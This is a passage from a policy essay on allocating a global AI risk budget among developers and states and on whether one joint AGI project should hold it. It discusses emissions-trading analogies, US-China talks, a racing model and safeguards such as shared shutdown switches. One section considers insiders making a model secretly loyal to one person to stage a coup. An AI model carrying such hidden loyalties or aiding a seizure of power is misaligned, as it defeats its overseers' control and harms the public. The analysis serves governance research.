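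For Giménez-Gómez and colleagues, the main advantage of the approach is that countries needn't agree on who should cut emissions and by how much. Each can base its claim on population, past emissions or anything else, and the rule reconciles the claims. But once the claims are known, choosing a rule amounts to choosing who makes the cuts. In the AI example, A would favour equal losses, B the Talmud rule, and C and D equal awards. Choosing the rule before anyone files a claim would help, but A would still have reason to favour equal losses because it already knows its claim will be large.

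Duro, Giménez-Gómez and Vilella returned to the subject in *The allocation of CO2 emissions as a claims problem* (2020). The Paris Agreement adopted only part of the idea. Countries choose their own targets, but the agreement has no formula for scaling them down when the total is too high.

### Is a claim to impose risk like a debt?

A creditor's claim is valid before anyone applies a rule, because the creditor lent the money. Aumann and Maschler write that in bankruptcy all the claims are "definitely valid" and there isn't enough money, whereas in the garment case the two claims can't both be justified. Developer A has lent nothing to the people it endangers. Its 120 units measure how much risk it creates, and creating risk doesn't by itself give a developer the right to continue.

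The axioms can't supply the missing justification, because they apply only to claims that someone has already accepted. Suppose the regulator decides that A can justify only 30 units, for services that people already depend on, and accepts the other three claims in full. The same proportional rule that gave A 50 units now gives it 20, with 40 for B, 13.3 for C and 26.7 for D. The regulator would need a moral or economic argument, like those in earlier sections about investment, benefit and equality, to choose between 30 and 120 as A's claim.

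The model doesn't include the people exposed to the risk. O'Neill notes in *Networks of Rights in Conflict* that many studies of compromise among rights concern claims that conflict only in their amounts, as when someone promises heirs more than the estate contains. A developer's claim to run a risk and another person's claim not to face it differ in kind. Reducing A's claim from 120 units to 40 fits it within the budget, but it still conflicts with the claim of someone in South who objects to facing any risk from A.

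The model also requires the rule to give out the full amount. That makes sense for money, since withholding a dollar from unpaid creditors helps none of them. Leaving a unit of risk unused makes everyone safer, but the four rules would distribute all 100 units even if the last 45 were worth very little to the developers.

One way to repair both omissions is to treat the public as a fifth claimant that asks for all 100 units to stay unused. Total claims would then be 340 units. The proportional rule would leave 29.4 units unused, equal awards 20, equal losses 40 and the Talmud rule 23.3. This is better than ignoring the public, but it makes 4 billion people a single claimant alongside four companies. If each of the three states filed a separate claim for 100 units, equal awards would leave 42.9 units unused instead of 20. The mathematics cannot determine how many claimants should represent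 the public. The vote on the size of the budget suggested earlier would give those people a say more directly.

Under the four rules, each developer's share of the budget also doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. If the budget and every claim were ten times larger, each award would be ten times larger too. Thomson describes this property as a substantial requirement, although people sometimes mistake it for a change of units. Scaling awards this way is reasonable for debts of $1,000 and $10,000. But a public willing to let A keep 40% of a 1 in 1,000 risk budget might want the largest source of danger to be cut first if the budget were 1 in 100.

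### Uses that remain

A regulator that has decided which claims are legitimate still has to reconcile them, and the axioms help it see a formula's side effects before companies exploit them. The proportional rule is the safest of the four if companies can easily create subsidiaries but auditors can check claims. If exaggeration is the bigger danger and the regulator can identify common ownership, equal awards is safer. Negotiators can't have every attractive property at once, because only the proportional rule resists both merging and splitting, and it doesn't guarantee the minimum for small claims.

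The guaranteed minimum could be useful even without a complete rule. In the example, the four minimums add up to 55 units. A regulator could distribute those and either leave the other 45 unused or hold them back for developers that prove their safety or offer large benefits. A and B would get 40 units between them, C would get 5, and D would get 10 without waiting for a reserve.

The regulator would have to fix the list of claimants first, because B and D could raise their combined minimum from 25 units to 33.3 by merging. It would also have to check D's plans, since D could raise its own minimum from 10 units to 25 by claiming 100 units.

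## Should the budget go to states first and to firms second?

In most of the examples so far, one regulator gives units directly to A, B, C and D. A real agreement would probably work at two levels. States would first divide the 100 units among themselves, and each government would then divide its share among the developers under its authority. Companies can't sign treaties, and a developer's own government can license it, search its data centres and fine it, while no worldwide body can. Governments that disagree about how to divide units fairly between companies could also sign the same treaty, because each could apply its own rule at home.

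### How the levels change the result

The table compares an equal split among developers with four two-level methods.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per developer, with no state level | 25 units | 25 units | 25 units | 25 units |
| Equal per state, then equal per developer | 16.7 units | 16.7 units | 33.3 units | 33.3 units |
| Equal per state, then by present risk | 22.2 units | 11.1 units | 33.3 units | 33.3 units |
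| By population, then by present risk | 5 units | 2.5 units | 35 units | 57.5 units |
| By present risk at both levels | 60 units | 30 units | 10 units | 0 units |

Equal shares at both levels give A and B a third less than a direct equal split would, because they are based in the same country. With population shares, North gets 7.5 units for two developers that now create 180 units of risk, and A has to cut its risk by 96%. C gets 15 units more than it now uses, and D gets 17.5 more than it plans to use, so 32.5 units would initially go unused.

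Present risk gives the same result with two levels as with one. Write w for the developer's own risk, S for the total risk of its state's developers and T for the world total. Then

allowance = budget × (S ÷ T) × (w ÷ S) = budget × (w ÷ T).

The state's total cancels out, as it does with user numbers or any other measure where a state's figure is the sum of its developers' figures. It doesn't cancel out with equal shares, because North counts as one state at the upper level and as two developers at the lower one. The choice of procedure may therefore move units from one developer to another, even when negotiators say they are choosing it only for convenience.

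Dividing the budget at two levels limits some of the manipulation possible under the earlier rules. If both levels use equal shares and A splits into two companies, three companies share North's 33.3 units. A's owners then hold 22.2 units and B holds 11.1, while C and D lose nothing. The dispute stays within North, whose government is best placed to find out who owns each company. States can manipulate the upper level in the same way, though. With equal shares per state, the European Union could claim one share as a bloc or 27 as separate member states.

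### Europe's experience with two levels

The European Union has divided a fixed total in this way. Under the Kyoto Protocol, it took on a joint target of 92% of its base-year emissions, which its 15 members then divided among themselves. The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) lists their targets in *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States* (2002). Luxembourg had to cut emissions to 72% of its base-year level and Germany and Denmark to 79%, while France could stay at 100% and Portugal could rise to 127%.

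No single principle produces those figures. The governments said they had considered expected economic growth, each country's mix of energy sources and the structure of its industry. The European Commission describes the targets as tailored to members' relative wealth, which fits Luxembourg and Portugal but not Germany and France, which were about equally rich. France already made most of its electricity from nuclear power and had fewer cheap emissions cuts left to make. The governments settled the percentages in 1998, years before they had final figures for the base-year emissions that the percentages applied to.

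According to the Commission, the EU and its members met their commitments. That is encouraging for bargaining among states, though the members had a common court and a common budget that already sent money to the poorer ones. They were also lucky that East German industry had collapsed after reunification and that Britain was replacing coal with gas to cut costs.

The lower level, from states to firms, went worse. When carbon trading began in 2005, each government wrote a national allocation plan, which set the total number of allowances for its power stations and factories and divided it among them. In an early version of their study, Ellerman and Buchner compared the plans with the first year's emissions, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

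| Country | Allowances for 2005 | Emissions in 2005 | Surplus or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | 51% surplus |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | 13% surplus |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | 4% surplus |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | 6% shortage |
| Britain | 206.0 | 242.5 | 18% shortage |

A surplus alone doesn't prove over-allocation, but Lithuania appears to have over-allocated, since only three of its installations were short of emission allowances. Governments had good reason to be generous because their own companies received the valuable allowances, while the damage from weaker limits spread across the world. Britain was stricter overall, but it placed most of its shortage on power stations, which faced little foreign competition, and spared its exporters.

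According to EWEA (2007), the European wind industry's association, the Commission said it had to give way to heavy lobbying to get the scheme started. It promised to be tougher in the second phase, but Rogge, Schleich and Betz (2006) found that the totals in 18 of the national plans for 2008 to 2012 were on average only about 3% lower than in the first phase. The Commission cut most of the plans, but Poland and Estonia sued, and in 2009 a European court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers. From 2013, a single EU-wide cap and common allocation rules replaced the national plans.

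The EU kept national shares for some emissions. Parltrack's *Air pollution, greenhouse gas emissions*, a record of EU legislation, notes that each member state still received a binding annual target for emissions outside the trading scheme, which come mostly from transport, buildings and farms. The EU could set limits centrally for individual large plants, but not for every car and boiler. Setting limits for four frontier developers would be easier still. Administrative convenience is therefore little reason to put states in the middle of an AI agreement. The main reason is political, since governments have the authority to bind companies.

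The over-allocation was also avoidable. In the first phase, governments set their industries' totals while those industries were lobbying them. If an AI treaty fixed North's share at 7.5 units before A and B lobbied North's government, that government could favour one of them only at the other's expense.

### Which state does a developer's risk belong to?

An AI developer's risk is harder to assign to one country than a power station's emissions, which all come from one place. Suppose A has its headquarters in North, trains its models in South, and has 300 million users in South and 200 million in North. If risk counts where the developer is based, North is responsible for all of A's 120 units. If it counts where training takes place, South is responsible for all of them. If it counts where people use the models, South is responsible for 72 units and North for 48.

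States would need to agree on one rule for assigning each developer's risk to a state. If North counted by training site and South by headquarters, each would assign A's risk to the other, and neither would subtract it from its share. Climate policy has a similar gap. The Kyoto Protocol counted emissions in the country where they occurred, but governments couldn't agree on how to assign emissions from international flights and shipping, so the national targets excluded them.

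Counting risk by where a model is used is the weakest option, because nobody can locate the users of a model whose weights are public, and a terrorist in one country can attack another. It also misses dangerous systems that a company runs only internally. Counting risk by where a model is trained suits inspectors, who can visit a building full of chips. But South would then use its share on a foreign company, and A could change which state is responsible by renting servers elsewhere.

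The state where a company has its headquarters is probably the best default. Its government has power over the company's executives, and all the company's models, released or not, fall under one account. But South's officials control access to the machines, so the treaty would have to oblige host states to admit inspectors.

The United States already takes the location of a company's headquarters into account in its chip controls. In November 2026 it tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a reposted news report, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies with American headquarters are exempt. The US government evidently trusts its own power over an American company in Malaysia more than it trusts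 the Malaysian government's power over a local company.

### Generous hosts and national champions

Dividing the budget among states by population would give A a strong reason to move from North to South. A has 5 units in North, while South has 17.5 that D doesn't need. If A moved and got all of those, the extra 12.5 units would be worth $1.25 billion a year at the earlier price of $100 million a unit. The move would do no harm in itself, because South would gain jobs and taxes and the total would stay within the budget. It would be much like buying South's spare units, except that South would have to collect payment in some way other than a sale.

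A's move does harm if South attracts A by supervising it loosely. Suppose South's auditors record 35 units of real risk as 17.5. If everyone else uses their full allowances, the world's total rises to 117.5 units while the official figure stays at 100. International auditors could prevent this by applying one method everywhere. The treaty could also keep counting A's risk against North's allowance for several years after A moves, which would remove most of the reason for a quick move.

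Governments may forbid companies to build data centres abroad. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said on 20 November that the United States would not allow its companies to do so. If he carried this out, headquarters and training site would nearly always be in the same country, and attribution would be easier. South would then have no foreign data centres to inspect or tax, and would lose one of its few sources of influence.

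A government can also favour a national champion, meaning a company whose success it treats as its own. North might give all 7.5 units to A because A supplies its armed forces, and B would have nobody to appeal to under a treaty that deals only with states. The EU restricts what members may do for favoured companies, but no worldwide body has comparable powers. A treaty could at least require each government to publish in advance its rule for dividing the units and to keep some for new domestic developers.

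If a government favours A when dividing a fixed share, it mainly hurts B. But it could also give A more room by accepting a low estimate of A's risk, which would hurt everyone. The problem is worse for North's own military projects, because North would be both the developer and the auditor. States might therefore divide the units at home, but they shouldn't be the only ones to measure how many are used.

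### Why companies can't divide the units themselves

North's government might prefer to let A and B negotiate their own split. American competition law makes that legally risky for them, as the consumers' lawsuit against four AI companies shows. The law treats agreements between competitors to limit output or divide a market as illegal, almost regardless of motive. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger.

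Companies can cooperate more safely on standards than on shares of the budget. An agreement on how to audit a model leaves each company free to build as much as it likes, but an agreement that A may use 5 units and B 2.5 limits how much each can build. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed in December to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027.

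A division that the government decides and enforces is much less exposed to competition lawsuits, because each company is obeying the law. This favours the two-level method over a private deal. North could also pass an exemption for private deals. The Defense Production Act, an American law of 1950, lets officials approve certain voluntary agreements and gives the participants a defence against competition lawsuits. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But an exemption from North wouldn't protect A and B from competition authorities in East and South. It would also let two incumbents legally discuss how much each may produce, which competition law is meant to prevent.

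### What would Washington and Beijing accept?

The division among states depends above all on the United States and China. Bargaining between them is harder because each cares about its position relative to the other as well as about the risk it faces. If both cut 50 units, both become safer, but any gain in rank for one is a loss for the other.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade if it wants a mutual deal. Their premise is plausible because China, unlike most countries that accepted a lower nuclear rank, is already a close second in AI.

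The threat is less certain to work. China has near-monopolies over critical minerals and has used them to retaliate against American tariffs. Chips are also becoming somewhat less useful as a threat. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Pressure could make refusing a deal worse for China, but it wouldn't make permanent second place more attractive.

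Amodei has the opposite worry. In his first essay on pacing, as quoted by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, he writes that slowing down within democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slowed by more than that lead, he argues, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would overtake them. In his second essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, who reviewed that essay, takes him to mean a pause that China doesn't join, and wants him to say whether he would support one that included every relevant country.

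Amodei's argument is a good reason not to adopt a strict risk budget alone, but not a reason to refuse a joint one. His limit on how far the United States can slow down applies when its rival keeps going at full speed. Under a treaty that bound both states and that each could verify, the United States could slow down by far more than the length of its lead.

Even if it acts alone, the United States may have more room to slow down than its lead in months suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies couldn't learn from American models, methods and data. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and slow down too. The article concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. Estimates of how much China gains by following vary widely, and they assume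 that it remains short of chips.

Qian doubts that any number would settle how large a lead is enough. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead before slowing down, "How far ahead is far ahead?" and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei advises keeping the lead as large as possible but doesn't specify when it is large enough. Qian argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to feel threatened, most of which have little to do with frontier AI. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the chips to turn that power into AI. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

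A few conversations in Washington are weak evidence about a whole government, but official statements fit Qian's account. Bessent said after the November summit that American companies needed to keep their technological lead, and he did not say what lead would be enough.

If Qian and Salib are both right, no fixed ratio between the two countries can work, because Beijing would see any margin that reassures Washington as second place. Both might still accept a margin that shrinks by an agreed date. Suppose North and East share 80 units and leave 20 for South. North begins with 60 and East with 20, and both move to 40 over ten years, so North's margin shrinks by 4 units a year. East can continue all its present work from the start and knows when it will have an equal allowance. North keeps a larger allowance during the years when it fears East most.

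Equal allowances in the tenth year wouldn't necessarily mean equal capability, because North would still have what it built with its larger allowance. East would ask for access to some of North's research, or for an earlier date for equal allowances. Before giving up any of its margin, North would want proof that East had no hidden projects. The schedule doesn't remove these disputes, but negotiators can trade dates and access.

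### The talks by December 2026

Talks between the U.S. and China haven't yet dealt with amounts of risk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a first dialogue on AI between the two governments in September. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

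On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared test methods would help with a risk budget because neither state will accept the other's risk estimates without them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI in a speech on the same trip. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be.

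The one concrete result Bessent gave was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding also requires neither side to give up any of its position, which probably made it easy to agree. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

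### States outside both blocs

Two states could agree to split the whole budget between themselves. If North and East took 50 units each, the total would meet the treaty's safety standard, but South, with more than half the world's people, would have no share and no vote.

In 2026 both powers were recruiting such countries. About two dozen have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, while China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July. Prothom Alo's *US to tell dozens of partner countries to pick sides* describes a draft letter in which the United States would warn 35 governments that they can't belong to both Pax Silica and a conflicting initiative. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organization. Reuters, which saw the draft, couldn't establish whether the United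 States would send it in that form.

If every country had to choose a side, the budget would first be split between two blocs, and smaller members would depend on Washington or Beijing for their units. These countries would do better to claim a share together, as the EU did under Kyoto, and divide it among themselves by their own rule. Several of them have minerals, sites for data centres or large markets to offer.

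Britain hopes to organise part of this group. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to reach a "pact" on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. One person familiar with the discussions said success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. But the plan needs US and Chinese approval, and few people know what form the pact would take. Officials expected to begin with private talks.

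The two leading states have a practical reason to include the others, even if they care little about fairness. A treaty that binds only North and East leaves A free to look for a host outside the treaty, and any risk that A creates there would be in addition to the 100 units.

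## Should one joint project hold the whole budget?

Every rule so far divides the 100 units among several developers. Governments could instead give the whole budget to one project, which would do all frontier work while everyone else stayed below a set level of capability. A, B, C and D would have to join the project, work for it or give up frontier research. Most plans of this kind aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all paid work.

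### Who would control it?

| Model | Who takes part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One government and its companies | That government |
| Multinational AGI consortium (MAGIC) | Any state that signs | Voting rule left open |
| "CERN for AI" | States that share the cost | One vote per state, if it copied CERN |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | The US, eight other founders and later investors | Votes by investment, 52% for the US |
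| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | The US, after consulting the others |

A national project needs the fewest agreements. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers how to make such a project less dangerous. It notes that the government could take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, and that a careless project might damage national security more than the current arrangement does.

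*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest international version of a joint project. Only the consortium could train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling as in MIRI's draft treaty. Cloud companies would block larger training runs everywhere else, and members would control chip exports. The consortium would first try to match existing models with ones it could prove safe, and build more capable ones only if that worked. *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same consortium, with world leaders and AI experts deciding when further progress is safe.

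CERN exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and small countries. Belfield thinks frontier AI has the same cost problem. Rivals can share CERN's research because it has little military use, but he considers a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable. He instead proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies, which he compares to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies would help to pay and could withdraw, but Washington would make the decisions. He admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

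Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave America's partners more power. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how it worked. Under the first agreement, in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% beyond the American share, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. A second agreement capped the American share at 40% from 1973. The United States could have built the network alone, but it shared control mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

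Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and ban frontier training outside the project. China could join later as an investor.

### Why rivals cut corners

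*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the formal case for having fewer projects. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety, so a team can win by skimping when μ is small.

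Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If they all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

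s = μ ÷ (en),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The cost of recklessness shrinks as n grows, because a team that seldom wins seldom causes the disaster itself. The gain from getting slightly ahead doesn't shrink, so with more teams each one takes less care.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it, so the risk is highest when the race is close. With e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

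| What teams know | Corners matter (μ = 1), 2 teams | Corners matter, 4 teams | Skill matters (μ = 4), 2 teams | Skill matters, 4 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 68% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 61% | 12% | 22% |

Going from two teams to four usually increases the risk of catastrophe. The exception is a race that depends on skill and in which each team knows only its own capability. In that race, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are four teams.

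In the model, letting teams know each other's progress never lowers the risk. This is a problem for a risk budget that depends on audits, because if auditors published how close B was to A, both might cut corners. Confidential audits would avoid this, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement. Plan A relies on its capability ceiling to remove the reward for getting ahead.

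A single team has nobody to beat, so its risk in the model is zero. This is the model's least believable result, because it assumes that a team willing to take every precaution can't fail. If nobody knows how to make a dangerous AI system safe, a project without rivals could still cause a catastrophe. Also, only the winner can do harm in the model, unlike in the running example.

### How much safer would one project have to be?

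If A, B, C and D each stay within a budget of 25 units of risk, the total is 100, and merging does not by itself lower it. If rivalry raises each one's risk by half, each creates 37.5 units and the total is 150. A joint project that used the full 100 units would then create 50 fewer units of risk.

Those extra 50 units exist only if auditors miss them. If auditors noticed the cut corners, each developer would have to do less work to get back to 25 units, so rivalry would reduce output but not safety. The argument from racing therefore depends on nobody being able to enforce the allowances, which is a serious possibility because such small risks are so hard to measure.

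In general, suppose n developers have x units each and rivalry multiplies their risk by k. If their failures are independent and rare, the joint project is safer when its own risk J satisfies

J < nkx,

which here means less than about 150 units. The condition is much stricter if the developers share their weaknesses. If all four always failed together, the total would be only 37.5 units, and the joint project would have to stay below that.

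Most real cases would fall in between. Let q be the fraction of each developer's risk that comes from a common flaw, one that causes all four to fail at once, and let the rest be independent. The total is then about

37.5q + 150(1 − q) = 150 − 112.5q.

This reaches 100 units when q is about 44%. A joint project using the whole budget is safer than the four rivals if the overlap is smaller than that, and more dangerous if it is larger. The calculation counts four simultaneous failures as one catastrophe, so it understates the danger from the rivals if four failures would do more damage than one.

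Forethought adds that competition sometimes improves safety. Companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to win customers who want reliable products. If those effects outweighed the pressure to hurry, k would be less than 1. At k = 0.8, the four developers would create 80 units, and the joint project would have to create fewer than 80 to be safer.

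### Power without rivals

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems, which makes their customers more capable too, but a project with no competitors could keep its best systems for itself. Rivals also have the experts and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Without rivals, insiders might find it easier to make a model secretly loyal to one person, and a small group could use such a model to stage a coup. A single project would probably also be closer to the government than any of several companies would be, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

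AI that stays under control could make the danger of concentrated power worse. AI 2040's *Plan A* warns that if a company makes its systems obedient, a tiny group might control the world's only superintelligent AI for several months. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI progress accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI would in effect become a world government.

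A budget that counts only accidents would leave out the risk that the people running a project seize power. The regulator should include that risk in the same total, even though the estimate would be no more than a guess. In the example, the joint project creates 50 fewer units of accident risk than the four rivals. Separate developers could attempt a seizure too, but if a permanent seizure would be as bad as the other catastrophes, the joint project loses its advantage once it raises the yearly chance of one by 1 in 2,000.

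The effect on model theft is less clear. One project would have fewer systems to guard and could get the best protection a government can provide. It would also be the most valuable target in the world, so spies would try harder and might start sooner. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones together. Forethought expects a merger would do more to protect models from ordinary criminals than from China.

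A single project might also settle on the wrong approach to safety. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. They suggest the consortium could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though a network would be harder to secure. Having four separate developers doesn't guarantee variety, because they might all use the same methods.

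A Western merger could also intensify the race with China. Forethought thinks China might respond by merging its own projects, stealing more, or trying to slow the Americans, such as by blockading Taiwan. A larger American lead would in principle leave more time for caution, but a government that had created the project to beat China would find it hard to pause.

In the racing model, merging teams can raise the chance of disaster. In a race where cutting corners on safety helps a team win and everyone's capability is public, the chance rises from 61% to 67% if four teams with an enmity of 0.5 merge into two hostile blocs with an enmity of 1. A joint project that includes both North and East avoids this increase, but one that includes only North and its friends may not.

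Forethought's judgement depends on two beliefs that many people in the field would dispute. One is that regulation can probably control the bad effects of racing between Western companies. The other is that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who thinks that chance is 50% could accept much more concentrated power in exchange for a slower race.

### Shared control, inspection and benefits

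Supporters of a joint project reply that its members can check one another. Forethought's 2026 proposal is more favourable to centralisation than its 2024 analysis, largely because a coalition would control the project. Each member would insist on safeguards because it would fear losing power to the others. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could decide most other matters alone.

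Two of the safeguards are technical. All founding governments would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The project would also encrypt each model and split it among the founders, so that nobody could use a stored copy unless six founders agreed. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so this protects stored copies better than working ones. According to the proposal, Washington might refuse the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

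Belfield's partnership relies more on openness between the partners. The United States would find it hard to start a secret training run or plan a surprise attack if allies and companies had to know about the work. The project could also give China edited versions of its risk assessments, which might reassure Beijing without helping it catch up. Belfield's International AI Agency could oversee the project.

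The benefits for outsiders are meant to make the monopoly tolerable. Countries that agreed to stay out of frontier training would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that didn't agree would lose all AI-related trade. A country in the Global South might find the offer generous or threatening, depending on whether it believed the promise.

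Forethought's earlier objection still applies, that once the project had enormous power, nothing might stop it from ignoring its rules. Customers mistreated by a monopoly can't move to a rival, so its good conduct depends on policies that it may be able to change. The shutdown switches are the best answer so far because they don't depend on the project's goodwill, but they are useful only if someone recognises a seizure of power in time. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty, says its author has grown more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve the problem of controlling AI.

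### A joint project above the line

Governments could also centralise only the most dangerous work. Forethought's draft treaty would centralise training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. DeepSeek-R1 would be just above MAGIC's threshold and about 250 times below the draft treaty's, so whether most of today's frontier companies keep an independent business depends on which threshold governments choose. Under the draft treaty, a member could still train a model above the threshold if the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the model wouldn't learn to automate AI research.

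Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to divide control by capability instead. The joint project would control systems that can do AI research, while companies could still develop helpful abilities such as forecasting. This would reduce the loss to the public and to the companies, but the author isn't sure that separating the two kinds of ability is technically possible.

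Another option is for the project to do the initial training and safety tests, while many companies adapt the models and sell access to them. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium for ordinary power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure licensed companies didn't copy the models or train them to do something dangerous. Customers would get some of the benefits of competition, though every company would depend on one supplier.

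A central body could also leave development to several companies but require each to get its approval before training a much more capable model. This would preserve rival teams and their different approaches, and a divided budget would need similar licensing anyway.

Each of these designs still requires the regulator to divide the budget. Suppose the joint project gets 60 units and four companies below the line share 40. If rivalry raises the companies' risk by half, they create 60 units of risk and the total rises to 120. The regulator would have to cut the joint project to 40 units to bring the total back to 100. It would still need a rule for dividing the 40 units among the companies.

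The joint project could start after a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes one way to end a treaty that restricts AI, which is to let a shared project resume the work while everyone else stays under the old limits. MIRI's draft treaty would make a globally monitored project one of the conditions for ending the treaty. The 2026 paper warns that such a project would need co-operation that may be unprecedented, and that it could become powerful compared with any single member state.

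### Votes, staff, sites and benefits

A joint project ends the argument over units, but the same parties then argue over who runs it. North would have 90% of the votes if they were allocated by present risk, but 7.5% if they were allocated by population. Intelsat's members had a similar choice of baseline. They based votes on expected telephone traffic and included long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

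The details of the voting rules could matter as much as the equity shares. In Forethought's plan, the United States holds 52% of the equity, the other founders 15%, and later investors up to 23%. The last 10% is for countries that stay out of frontier training. If all the equity counted, the United States would need almost every other founder, or some of the other shareholders, to reach two-thirds. But companies get no votes for their equity. If they bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only the remaining 77%, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and only the separate requirement for six founders would restrain it.

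The project would also have to choose a contractor. If it hired only A, then A would run all 100 units and B would lose its frontier business, which would benefit A even more than grandfathering would. Intelsat gave members contracts in proportion to their investment, but only when their bids were competitive on price and quality. A similar rule would favour A, since D has no record of frontier work.

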